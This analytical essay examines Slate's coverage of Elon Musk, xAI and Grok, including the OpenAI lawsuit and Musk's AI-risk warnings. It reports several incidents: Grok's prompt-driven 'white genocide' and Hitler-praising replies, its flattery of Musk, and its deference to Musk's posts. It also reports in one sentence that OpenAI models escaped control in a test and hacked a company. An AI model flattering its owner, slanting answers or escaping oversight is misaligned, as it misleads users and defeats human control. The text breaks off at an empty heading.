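# Nitish Pahwa's Slate writing on Elon Musk, xAI and Grok

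## Nitish Pahwa, Slate and the company behind Grok

Nitish Pahwa writes about technology and business for Slate, an American online magazine of news and commentary. Pahwa's subjects include Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and in 2023 he founded an artificial intelligence company, xAI. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that people can use privately and that also replies to them publicly on X. Pahwa has also written about the wider AI industry, including how it advertises itself and the Pope's objections to it.

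Pahwa's articles combine company names, dates and business history with open opinion and a good deal of mockery. In an article on the February 2026 Super Bowl, he calls the film director Spike Lee and the former football player Marshawn Lynch "former crypto shills" and Meta's chief executive Mark "Masculine Energy" Zuckerberg. Because this is commentary, the facts and the opinions have to be judged separately, since either can be sound when the other is not.

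### The articles

Pahwa's byline is confirmed on one article about Musk, dated June 15, 2026, which covers his "trillion-dollar week". Two earlier Slate articles cover Grok, one from May 2025 about the chatbot's political answers and one from January 2026 about its sexualised images of real people. Whether Pahwa wrote either is unconfirmed. AllSides' *Musk Built the MAGA Chatbot of His Dreams* (2025) reproduces the opening of the May article without naming an author.

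Pahwa's views on AI in general also appear in his Super Bowl article and in one praising *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) that Pope Leo XIV published on May 25, 2026. Outside Slate, the May 2025 article circulates only as an opening paragraph, and the Super Bowl article only as a handful of quoted passages.

### Advertising, bubbles and the Pope

The Super Bowl, American football's championship game, has some of the most expensive commercial breaks on television. Briefly's *The Biggest Star of the Super Bowl Isn't an Athlete* quotes Pahwa's opening complaint that hardly anyone can remember the previous year's AI advertisements, on which Meta, OpenAI and Google had together spent tens of millions of dollars. Pahwa then describes the new advertisements. Meta was selling Oakley sunglasses with its AI built in as "Athletic Intelligence", and the delivery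 company Instacart had hired the singer Benson Boone and the actor Ben Stiller for a dance-off about bananas.

Along with the jokes, Pahwa makes an argument about money, which is quoted at greatest length in Slashdot's *Do Super Bowl Ads For AI Signal a Bubble About to Burst?* The editors there credit only "the tech/business writer at Slate", but the date and subject match Pahwa's article. Pahwa recalls earlier years when a single industry advertised heavily during the Super Bowl shortly before collapsing. Start-ups such as Pets.com advertised in 2000, as the dot-com boom was ending. Ameriquest, a lender that specialised in risky subprime mortgages, was a conspicuous advertiser in the middle of that decade and folded in 2007. Cryptocurrency companies, including Sam Bankman-Fried's, advertised in 2022, and the crash came later that year. Pahwa asks whether AI companies will collapse next.

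AI featured in 15 of the 66 advertisements, a little under a quarter, according to iSpot figures cited by Marketing Brew (2026). But the historical pattern is weak evidence, because Pahwa picked the examples after the crashes had happened. A fair test would also have to count the industries that bought a lot of airtime and then did well. One Slashdot reader made this point with Apple's 1984 commercial for the Macintosh. The advertisers' finances also differed, since Pets.com was a young company funded by investors, while Google and Amazon, two of the advertisers in 2026, had large profitable businesses.

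Pahwa's better argument, which doesn't depend on the Super Bowl, is that the biggest AI companies are passing enormous sums among themselves, so that one firm's share price rests on a second firm's projections, which rest on a third firm's success. Suppose a chip maker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can book the spending as revenue, its shares rise, and it has more to invest. This can continue for some time, but eventually customers outside the group have to pay for what the developer makes. If too few do, the losses spread to every company in the group.

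That is a real weakness, though Pahwa overstates it by writing that the companies trade "exclusively with one another". Subscribers were already paying for chatbots, and Marketing Brew noted that OpenAI was also bringing advertising into ChatGPT, another source of outside money. Pahwa can fairly say that the public had not shown much enthusiasm for what the industry was promoting. The Slate article cites surveys in which consumers were "mostly negative" about AI-generated advertisements. The Washington Post, which Slashdot quotes alongside the article, put AI companies' spending on AI-related advertising in the previous year at more than $1.7 billion.

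Pahwa gave no date for a crash. Four months after the Super Bowl, investors were buying shares in SpaceX, which by then included xAI, at a valuation of well over a trillion dollars. Anyone who had taken the game as a signal to sell would have been early, but this does not prove Pahwa wrong, because a bubble can grow for years before it bursts.

The article on the encyclical points to different worries. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo warns that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. Someone can praise the letter without agreeing with all of these charges, but those about power and truth are close to what a critic of Musk would say about a man who owns a social network and the chatbot that answers questions on it.

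In the Super Bowl article, at least, Pahwa is concerned first with ordinary harms: money badly invested, and products pushed at people who have not asked for them. Existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, does not come up in the quoted passages. This is only weak evidence about whether Pahwa takes the danger seriously, since hardly anyone would raise human extinction in an article about television commercials. Pahwa's view matters for the articles on Musk because Musk gave that danger as a reason for founding xAI.

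### What xAI and Grok are

Musk started xAI in July 2023. Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) recounts his stated plan to build a "maximally curious" AI that seeks the truth, on the reasoning that such an AI would find humanity interesting and therefore be inclined to help it survive. That last step is doubtful, because someone can be curious about a living thing and still harm it. Rumage, in *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, describes a second, less lofty aim, which was to make generative AI less "woke". Both aims have stayed with Grok, and it is often hard to tell which one Musk has in mind when he praises it.

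Grok is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. xAI released it to a small group of testers in November 2023. The name is a verb from Robert Heinlein's science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and xAI modeled the chatbot's manner on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. At first only paying subscribers to X could use it. In December 2024 X opened it to everyone, with a limit of ten messages every two hours for nonpaying users, according to Slashdot's *ElonMusk's AI Chatbot 'Grok' is Now Free to All X Users*. New versions followed, including Grok 3 in February 2025 and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Grok (chatbot)*, Grok 4.1 that November.

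When Grok 3 came out, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) explained that Grok differs from other chatbots that can search the web because it is connected directly to X and can build answers from what people are posting there. Someone reading an argument on X can also ask Grok a question in a reply, and its answer appears publicly in the thread. By the spring of 2025 users did this habitually, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes them calling on Grok as a referee.

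Grok's failures are unusually easy to document because it answers in public on X. Thousands of people may see a terrible answer within minutes, and reporters can link to the original. With another company's chatbot, one person sees the answer and perhaps takes a screenshot. This may explain some of the gap between Grok's reputation and its rivals'. But a bad answer in a public thread also does more damage than the same answer in a private chat, and the company chose to put Grok in public threads.

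### The system prompt

Much of the dispute over Grok's behaviour concerns its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. For example, a company might write, "Answer in at most three sentences, and never recommend a particular share." Users normally do not see these instructions. When someone types a question, the company's software puts the instructions before it, adds the earlier conversation and any posts or web pages found by a search, and passes everything to the model as one long text for it to continue. The model has no separate place to store its rules. It follows the instructions because training has made it likely to follow text in that position, but it does so imperfectly and sometimes applies them to questions they were never meant for.

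Someone with access to a model's system prompt can edit a few lines of text, and the next answer to any user may be different. Changing what the model has learned requires further training, which takes time and a lot of computing power.

In an early example from February 2025, a line in Grok's system prompt made it leave out results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported for Fortune that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Even if that account is correct, xAI still has a problem, because one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner.

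Grok may give a strange answer because of something it picked up in training, because it found a bad post on X, or because somebody at xAI told it what to say. Outsiders can't always tell these causes apart. A critic needs some evidence of the cause to blame Musk personally for an answer, but less to blame xAI, since the company chose the training, the connection to X and the instructions.

### The trillion-dollar week

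xAI, the company behind Grok, acquired X in 2025. The Slate article of that May put the word "acquire" in quotation marks because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. It also expressed amazement that investors valued xAI at $80 billion, 800 times its $100 million revenue of the year before. In early 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, and the combined company now launches rockets, sells Starlink satellite internet access, runs the social network X and operates Grok.

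SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Trading began on Friday, June 12, and the price rose 19.2 percent that day, to $160.95. Musk's roughly 6.4 billion shares were then worth $1.03 trillion, by the calculation in Axios' *The first trillionaire* (2026), and his Tesla stock added another $340 billion. This made Musk the first person with a fortune above a trillion dollars on paper, though nobody could sell that many SpaceX shares at that price.

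Pahwa's article, published the following Monday, contrasted this new wealth with Musk's conduct online. Other journalists had noticed the same contrast. Axios' *Elon Musk's age of impunity* (2026) reported that Musk was stoking far-right culture wars on X on the eve of the sale, and that years of such behaviour had left investors indifferent to things that would end almost any other chief executive's career.

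The contrast is easy to understand as a moral complaint, but it is less reliable as an account of what investors think. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares had to buy X and Grok along with the rockets and satellites, so the share price doesn't show whether buyers approved of Musk's posts, put up with them or never read them.

Musk's voting control of the company is better evidence for the charge of impunity than the size of his fortune. The Ringer's *Is SpaceX Really Worth Trillions?* (2026) reports that Musk owns 46 percent of SpaceX but controls more than 80 percent of the votes. Shareholders who object to what Musk posts, or to what Grok does, can sell their shares but cannot outvote him.

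## Musk's warnings about AI and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Because shareholders cannot outvote Musk, his beliefs about the dangers of xAI's technology matter a lot. He had been warning about those dangers for nine years when he founded the company. His warnings first spread widely in 2014, after he called AI probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* quotes his comparison of AI developers to the man in a story who summons a demon, sure that he can control it with a pentagram and holy water. Musk added that he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international regulation.

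Musk also invested early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had argued for such a venture in an email to Musk that May, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk later made much the same argument for his own companies.

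Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. On February 17, 2023, after Microsoft had invested billions more in the company, he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company" effectively controlled by Microsoft. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI had combined a nonprofit with a profit-making business since March 2019.

### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Popular Science reported that the more than 1,100 signatories wanted a six-month halt to work on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Independent experts would work out safety rules during the halt. The signatories described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race".

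Musk was already the director of an AI company, X.AI Corp, which was formed on March 9, according to a Nevada business filing that Fortune (2023) reported in April. In an interview that month, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he was a "big fan" of regulating AI, which he considered more dangerous than cars or rockets. He announced xAI in July. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) set the announcement beside his old warnings and noted that Musk had never before gone into AI on his own.

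Musk's explanation was his theory that a curious AI would want humanity to survive. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, pointed out that Altman shared Musk's fear of extinction, and that both men were responding by trying to build the AI they feared.

Musk's later explanations were more fatalistic. On the livestream that introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. In an interview a year later, he advised people to "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) emphasized the timing, because the day after the recording OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up. The coincidence is embarrassing, but Musk could hardly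 have ignored an incident that OpenAI had not yet announced.

In August 2026 Musk gave a different reason to employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

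A month later, Musk backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for slower AI development. He posted "Dario is right" on X, according to *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* (Prior, 2026). *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) named Altman as another backer of such calls.

### The lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman in early 2024 (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024, *Sam Altman is 'perverting' OpenAI's mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit*). He complained that OpenAI had promised to develop AI as a nonprofit, for everyone's benefit, but had instead set up a profit-making business and restricted access to its technology. Ingram's *When the worst person you know makes a good point* lists the legal claims as breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to put someone else's interests before one's own) and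 unfair business practices. Musk wanted OpenAI to open up its technology and return his money.

OpenAI answered within days. *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported its complaint that Musk had sued only once the company was making meaningful progress without him. *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) described the ruder response of OpenAI's lawyers in court. The lawyers also suggested that Musk was using the case to gain access to OpenAI's proprietary technology.

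Musk withdrew the suit after a few months, then filed a new one in federal court on August 5, 2024. He added a racketeering claim, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had conspired to defraud him from the start. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss this suit too. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*, thought Musk's prospects were poor.

OpenAI's main defence was that Musk had known about plans for a profit-making company and had wanted to run one. OpenAI published an email from November 2015 in which Musk wrote that the nonprofit structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI also said he had proposed merging it with Tesla and had asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

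The email is awkward for Musk, but less damaging than it looks. A donor can suggest one structure, give money on the terms agreed instead, and still object when those terms change. Musk's demand for control is harder to explain away, because it suggests he would have accepted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he was in charge.

In February 2025, while the lawsuit was pending, Musk, xAI and a group of investment firms offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* that Musk's lawyer presented the bid as a way to turn OpenAI back into a charitable research laboratory. Altman declined and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. A successful bid would also have given Musk control of a leading competitor of xAI.

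The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had chosen some of Musk's claims for early trial because she saw a public interest in settling them quickly, according to Local News Matters (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists these claims as unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than their promised purpose. Fortune (2026) called the suit a longshot. In the United States, state attorneys general are usually responsible for holding a charity to its purposes, and donors often have trouble getting a court to hear them.

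Musk spent three days on the stand and sometimes lost his temper, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). He said OpenAI's leaders had misled him into donating $38 million. He testified that he had not objected to a small profit-making subsidiary, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* also includes his account that OpenAI began with an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Altman testified on May 12. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, describes him defending himself against the charge that he "stole a charity".

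The jury never decided whether he had, because on May 18 it found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. KTVU's *Live updates* puts the time limits at two to three years. Such limits generally run from when the person suing knew of the harm, or should have known. Three years before the August 2024 filing was August 2021, when OpenAI had already had its profit-making arm for more than two years. Musk therefore needed to show that the real betrayal came later, or that he could not have spotted it sooner.

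PBS reported that the dismissal ended the trial. The jury decided only the question of timing, so the dismissal did not clear OpenAI of abandoning its mission. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the jury's finding before a court could consider what OpenAI owed its early donors.

### Do Musk's actions fit his warnings?

People who call Musk a hypocrite about AI may mean that his actions contradict his warnings, that he doesn't believe the warnings, or that the warnings are false. These are separate charges, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

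The pause letter and the new company are strictly compatible, though they appear contradictory. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop at the level of GPT-4, and in March 2023 xAI had no model. Someone can also want a rule that binds everybody while refusing to stop alone, just as a government can support a disarmament treaty but keep its weapons until the others sign. Musk's support for Amodei in September 2026 can be defended in the same way. In both cases, though, he stood to gain commercially, because a halt by the leading companies gives the others time to catch up.

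Musk defends xAI by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that adding a safer competitor is better than staying out. A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if an existing company builds powerful AI first but 5 percent if a careful newcomer does, and the newcomer has a one-in-five chance of winning. Its entry lowers the overall risk from 10 percent to 9. But suppose the extra competition makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk to 12 percent if an existing company wins and 6 percent if the newcomer does. The overall risk is then 10.8 percent, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

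So the defence holds only if xAI is much safer than its rivals, has a real chance of winning, and doesn't speed up the race much. Musk himself cast doubt on its chance of winning when he said under questioning at the trial that xAI was one of several companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and that it probably wouldn't be first, according to The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*. A company can still influence the others without winning, by setting a standard or having a say in regulation. Whether xAI is safer depends on how it has run Grok, and Landymore takes the chatbot's record as proof that Musk is unsuited to the job.

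Each attempt to create a safer AI company has added another competitor. OpenAI was supposed to be the safer alternative to Google. When Musk lost confidence in it, he tried to build a counterweight through Tesla, according to an email shown at the trial. He later founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI.

Landymore thinks that Musk's August 2026 argument makes no sense, since it shouldn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. But it could matter, because the builder might influence what the AI goes on to do. Parents can't control a grown child, but they have usually had some influence on what sort of adult the child becomes. Musk's argument still needs a reason to think that his company would be a better influence on the AI than others would, and Landymore reports none from the meeting.

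Musk's remarks about enjoying the ride are the hardest to reconcile with his other statements. They suggest that nobody can do anything about AI, but two months later he supported a slowdown, which has little point unless companies like his can do something. He might answer that AI is certain to escape control eventually but that extra time is still worth having. That position is coherent, but it would be a reason against hurrying to build AI first.

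### Are the warnings sincere, and are they true?

No known article by Pahwa covers Musk's warnings or the lawsuit. Another writer attacked the warnings in Slate in March 2023, within days of the pause letter. *Elon Musk is the A.I. threat*, a forum post by C C (2023), includes the opening of that article, and a reader's comment there names the writer as Niedermeyer. Niedermeyer argued that existential risk was central to Musk's "personal branding" and a sales pitch for his companies. In Niedermeyer's view, talk of future machines distracted from Tesla's driving software, which was already endangering people by encouraging drivers to trust it too much.

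Branding can't fully explain Musk's warnings. He gave his MIT talk nine years before he had a chatbot to sell, and he donated $38 million to a nonprofit meant to deal with the problem. He also used the same language in private. When Altman messaged him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He could still have other motives. He could both fear AI and want to own it, and the fear may even make him want it more if he trusts nobody else with it.

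OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk acted only when he saw OpenAI succeeding as a competitor to xAI. The timing of the lawsuit fits that claim, since he filed it after xAI had released Grok. The timing of the grievance behind it doesn't fit as well, because he posted about the "maximum-profit company" 20 days before X.AI Corp. was formed, though he may have been planning the company by then.

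Musk's character is almost no evidence of whether his warnings are true. Samrat X and Sharma accept that the industry's leaders may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. In 2023 Niedermeyer called the existential risk from language models "entirely theoretical". Three years later, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked a real company. This is far from human extinction, but it is the kind of failure of control Musk had described, and it makes Niedermeyer's phrase look dated. The criticism of Tesla does not depend on that claim, because driving software can kill people now whether or not later AI threatens everyone.

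The lawsuit's merits should likewise be judged separately from Musk's motives. In *Elon Musk makes a good point*, Ingram accepts that "naked self-interest" may be driving Musk but still asks what happened to OpenAI's promises, a fair question for any donor or regulator to ask the company. OpenAI had promised to share its knowledge, partly so that outsiders could watch for worrying developments, and Ingram thinks this promise helped it raise money.

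Musk is poorly placed to raise this, however, and not only because he owns a competitor. In January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". There was a safety argument for that view, because publishing the design of a dangerous system makes it available to people who would misuse it. Musk's demand that OpenAI open up its technology is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a demon.

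Mother Jones' *The Girls Are Fighting, AI Edition* (2026) objected instead that OpenAI had openly given up responsibility for ensuring safety while the two men fought over its corporate structure. The trial could have changed who ran, funded and profited from OpenAI, but a ruling on its structure would not by itself have made its models safer, because a nonprofit can also build a dangerous system.

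## Grok's political answers and the promise of truth-seeking AI

Musk's defence of xAI works only if the company's AI is much safer than its rivals'. He planned to make it safer by building an AI that looks for the truth. In his April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, he called the future product "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", and complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He saw this as a safety problem as well as a political one, and once told Altman that training an AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly.

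### From curiosity to care

Musk's theory that a curious AI would help humanity survive assumes that xAI can train an AI whose strongest drive is to understand the universe, that such an AI would find people unusually interesting, and that it would want to preserve what interests it. This argument has problems even without considering Grok itself, which Fortune called a weird way to pursue AI safety.

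The argument's weakest step is from being interested in people to caring what happens to them. An entomologist may be fascinated by beetles and still pin them to a board. A curious AI might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone, and it might be satisfied with a small captive population. Its interest in people would also have to compete with its other interests, for example if it wanted land and energy for a vast physics experiment.

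A defender of Musk could reply that a living civilization, unlike a museum of one, keeps producing new things to study. That gives a curious AI some reason to keep people around, but it could keep them the way zoos keep animals, and most people want a better future than that.

Seeking the truth is also different from telling it, and Musk's slogan doesn't distinguish between them. A spy's job, for example, involves both finding out the truth and lying. Honesty is probably more useful for safety than truth-seeking, because people could ask an honest AI what it was planning and act on the answer.

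Grok can provide evidence of whether xAI knows how to build an AI that follows the facts even when its owner dislikes them, but nobody can use a chatbot to test whether a far more powerful AI would want to keep humanity alive.

### The "oddest" AI company

*Musk Built the MAGA Chatbot of His Dreams*, published by Slate in May 2025, describes a spectacular failure to build such a chatbot. MAGA stands for "Make America Great Again", Donald Trump's slogan and the name of his political movement. The article's byline is unconfirmed, so its opinions can't safely be attributed to Pahwa.

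The article's opening, as it appears in AllSides, calls xAI "perhaps the oddest" company in the AI boom. The article jokes about Grok's name and xAI's valuation, but it calls the company "so bizarre" because its chatbot keeps bringing up "white genocide" whatever anyone asks.

The name is harmless. The valuation is a fairer target for criticism, though investors in a young company are paying for revenue they expect later. The company reported 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, including X's, and an operating loss twice as large. It had grown a great deal, partly by absorbing X, but was still far from profitable. Neither the name nor the finances are much evidence of whether Grok is truthful, and the article was right to treat the "white genocide" replies as the bigger story.

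### May 14, 2025

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory about a supposed campaign to wipe out white people. Its South African version centres on attacks on white farmers. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has promoted it. About a month before the incident, Grok had checked one of his posts on the subject and replied that "no trustworthy sources" backed his claim.

For a few hours on Wednesday, May 14, Grok brought up white genocide in replies to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for statistics on Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop, and got a reply that raised the subject.

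xAI explained two days later that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions for Grok's replies on X, at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and "core values". The company did not name the person. It began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to make the chatbot more transparent and reliable.

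Grok had already produced its own explanation. Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* describes a screenshot, posted by the sociologist and New York Times columnist Zeynep Tufekci, in which Grok gave what it called the "verbatim instruction" from its system prompt, to "accept the narrative" of white genocide in South Africa. The screenshot alone would prove little, because a chatbot can invent a plausible instruction. But a chatbot can also repeat text that is in its prompt, and xAI's statement confirmed that someone had added an instruction of this general kind. The exact wording remains uncertain.

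That would explain why Grok brought up South Africa when asked about a baseball shortstop. The model had to continue a text that contained both the question and a forceful passage about white genocide, and it sometimes failed to ignore the passage.

The failure also exposed the change. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, only the few people who asked them would have seen altered answers, and the change might have gone unnoticed for weeks. The incident is therefore little guide to how often anyone has altered Grok more skilfully.

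xAI's account of how this happened is credible. Its suggestion that one person acted without permission is harder to assess. Nolan had reported much the same excuse in February, when xAI blamed a single employee for the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism. Both changes moved Grok towards its owner's interests or opinions. If employees had been altering the prompt at random, some of their changes should have gone against him. This still doesn't show that Musk ordered anything, because employees who know what the boss wants may try to supply it without being asked.

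### The posts praising Hitler

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and by July 6 Grok's published system prompt included an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

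On July 8 Grok began praising Adolf Hitler. In a reply about the floods that had just killed more than 100 people in Texas, it named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". It treated a Jewish-sounding surname as suspicious, used a catchphrase antisemites use to blame Jews for bad events, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. PolitiFact reported that xAI temporarily took the chatbot offline. GBH (2025) noted that X's chief executive resigned the next day without giving a reason.

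Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologized on July 12 and said that an update to code outside the language model had been active for 16 hours and had brought back some old instructions. The instructions were for Grok to be "maximally based" (Musk's favourite praise for people who defy liberal opinion), to "tell it like it is", not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to match the "tone, context and language" of the posts it was answering.

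The last instruction probably caused much of the problem. The surname came from a troll account that had celebrated the deaths of children in the floods, apparently to provoke people. If the replies to such a post are furious, a chatbot told to match their tone is likely to write another furious reply. Musk was right that users could manipulate Grok, but this was partly because his company had told it to go along with them.

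xAI's explanation is still incomplete. None of the lines it quoted mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitism must have come from posts on X, from the model's training, or from both. And on July 9, the day after the worst posts, xAI released a new model, Grok 4. Someone asked it for a one-word answer to which group was mainly responsible for mass migration to the West, and according to The Intercept (2025) it answered "Jews". The demand for a single word was a trap, since it left no room to reject the question, but Grok could have refused to answer.

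xAI restored the permission to be "politically incorrect" on July 15, a week after the outburst. The company apparently did not think that this line was enough by itself to make Grok praise Hitler.

No article by Pahwa on the July posts has been found. The posts came after the Slate article called Grok the MAGA chatbot of Musk's dreams, and they at first seem to support that description strongly.

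### The New York Times study

Better evidence comes from an experiment that The New York Times published in September 2025 in "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its developer interface, which let the reporters supply the system prompt themselves. They ran the same questions under the prompts xAI had used at different times, so they could see how much the instructions alone changed the answers.

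By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article excerpted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left.

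Some of Grok's answers changed sharply. Under the May 16 prompt, it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. On July 8 it said there were potentially infinite genders, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

KRWG (2025) recounts another of the newspaper's examples, in which a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's best-known worries.

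The study is convincing evidence that the instructions affected Grok's answers, because it used the same questions with different prompts. The reporters also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses without the political instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. But 41 survey questions are a small sample of what people ask, and the tests did not fully reproduce conditions on X, where Grok also reads the surrounding thread.

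Grok's answers could also move to the right without becoming less accurate. Musk could say that Grok and its rivals had all learned a liberal bias from the internet and that xAI was correcting it, which may be true for some of the questions. But nobody discovered anything about gender between July 8 and July 11, and the greatest threat to Western civilization did not change overnight. If xAI had been correcting errors, it could have pointed to the evidence that each old answer got wrong. On political violence, Grok's answer changed after Musk complained about it, whereas an answer based on the facts would have explained that counting incidents and counting deaths can give different results.

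### Does "MAGA chatbot" fit?

The label is close to describing what Musk wanted. Platformer explains that he advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least compromised by liberal dogma. He also shared research that placed Grok nearer the political centre than its rivals, a more modest ambition. But there is a lot of evidence against the label as a description of what Grok tells people.

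A test soon after Grok's launch in 2023 placed it on the political left, slightly further left than ChatGPT, and Musk promised immediate action to make it more neutral. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Has a Problem* describes Trump supporters on X who asked Grok to confirm their beliefs and were annoyed when it wouldn't. Even during the July 2025 outburst, Grok swore at Poland's centrist prime minister, Donald Tusk, and also attacked the right-wing party that opposes him. This fits a chatbot instructed to be offensive better than one that consistently favors a party.

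A more recent exchange supports both sides. In November 2026 Musk asked Grok whether a meme about "white guilt", which played down the Atlantic slave trade, was true, and Grok judged it "mostly accurate". *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when another user asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, Grok said yes and quoted the account's praise for Nazis. Landymore treats this as ironic, but each person may have received the answer their question invited. If so, Grok was agreeing with whoever asked, and its contradiction of Musk is less impressive than it looks.

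When Grok's answers lean politically, they often lean towards Musk's own views. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reported that, shortly after Grok 4's release, the AI researcher Simon Willison found that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said that nobody had told it to do this. The model had apparently reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and so had looked up what its company or owner thought. xAI then told it to base its answers on independent analysis.

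In November 2025 Grok began flattering Musk to a ridiculous degree. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* lists Grok's claims that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and a better pitcher than the baseball great Randy Johnson. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok with hostile prompts. Many users were certainly competing to get the silliest answer, but that doesn't explain why Grok produced such answers so readily.

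At a New York Times conference in November 2026, Musk said "I'm not MAGA", at least if the word means blind loyalty to Republican policy. Molloy (2026), in *Elon Musk Isn't "MAGA"?*, disputes his claim to be a moderate. Musk's views overlap with those of Trump's movement but are not identical to them, so "Musk's chatbot" would be more accurate than "MAGA chatbot". It would also make the conflict with truth-seeking clearer, since a truth-seeking chatbot should not keep arriving at one man's opinions.

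### Control of Grok and the danger to humanity

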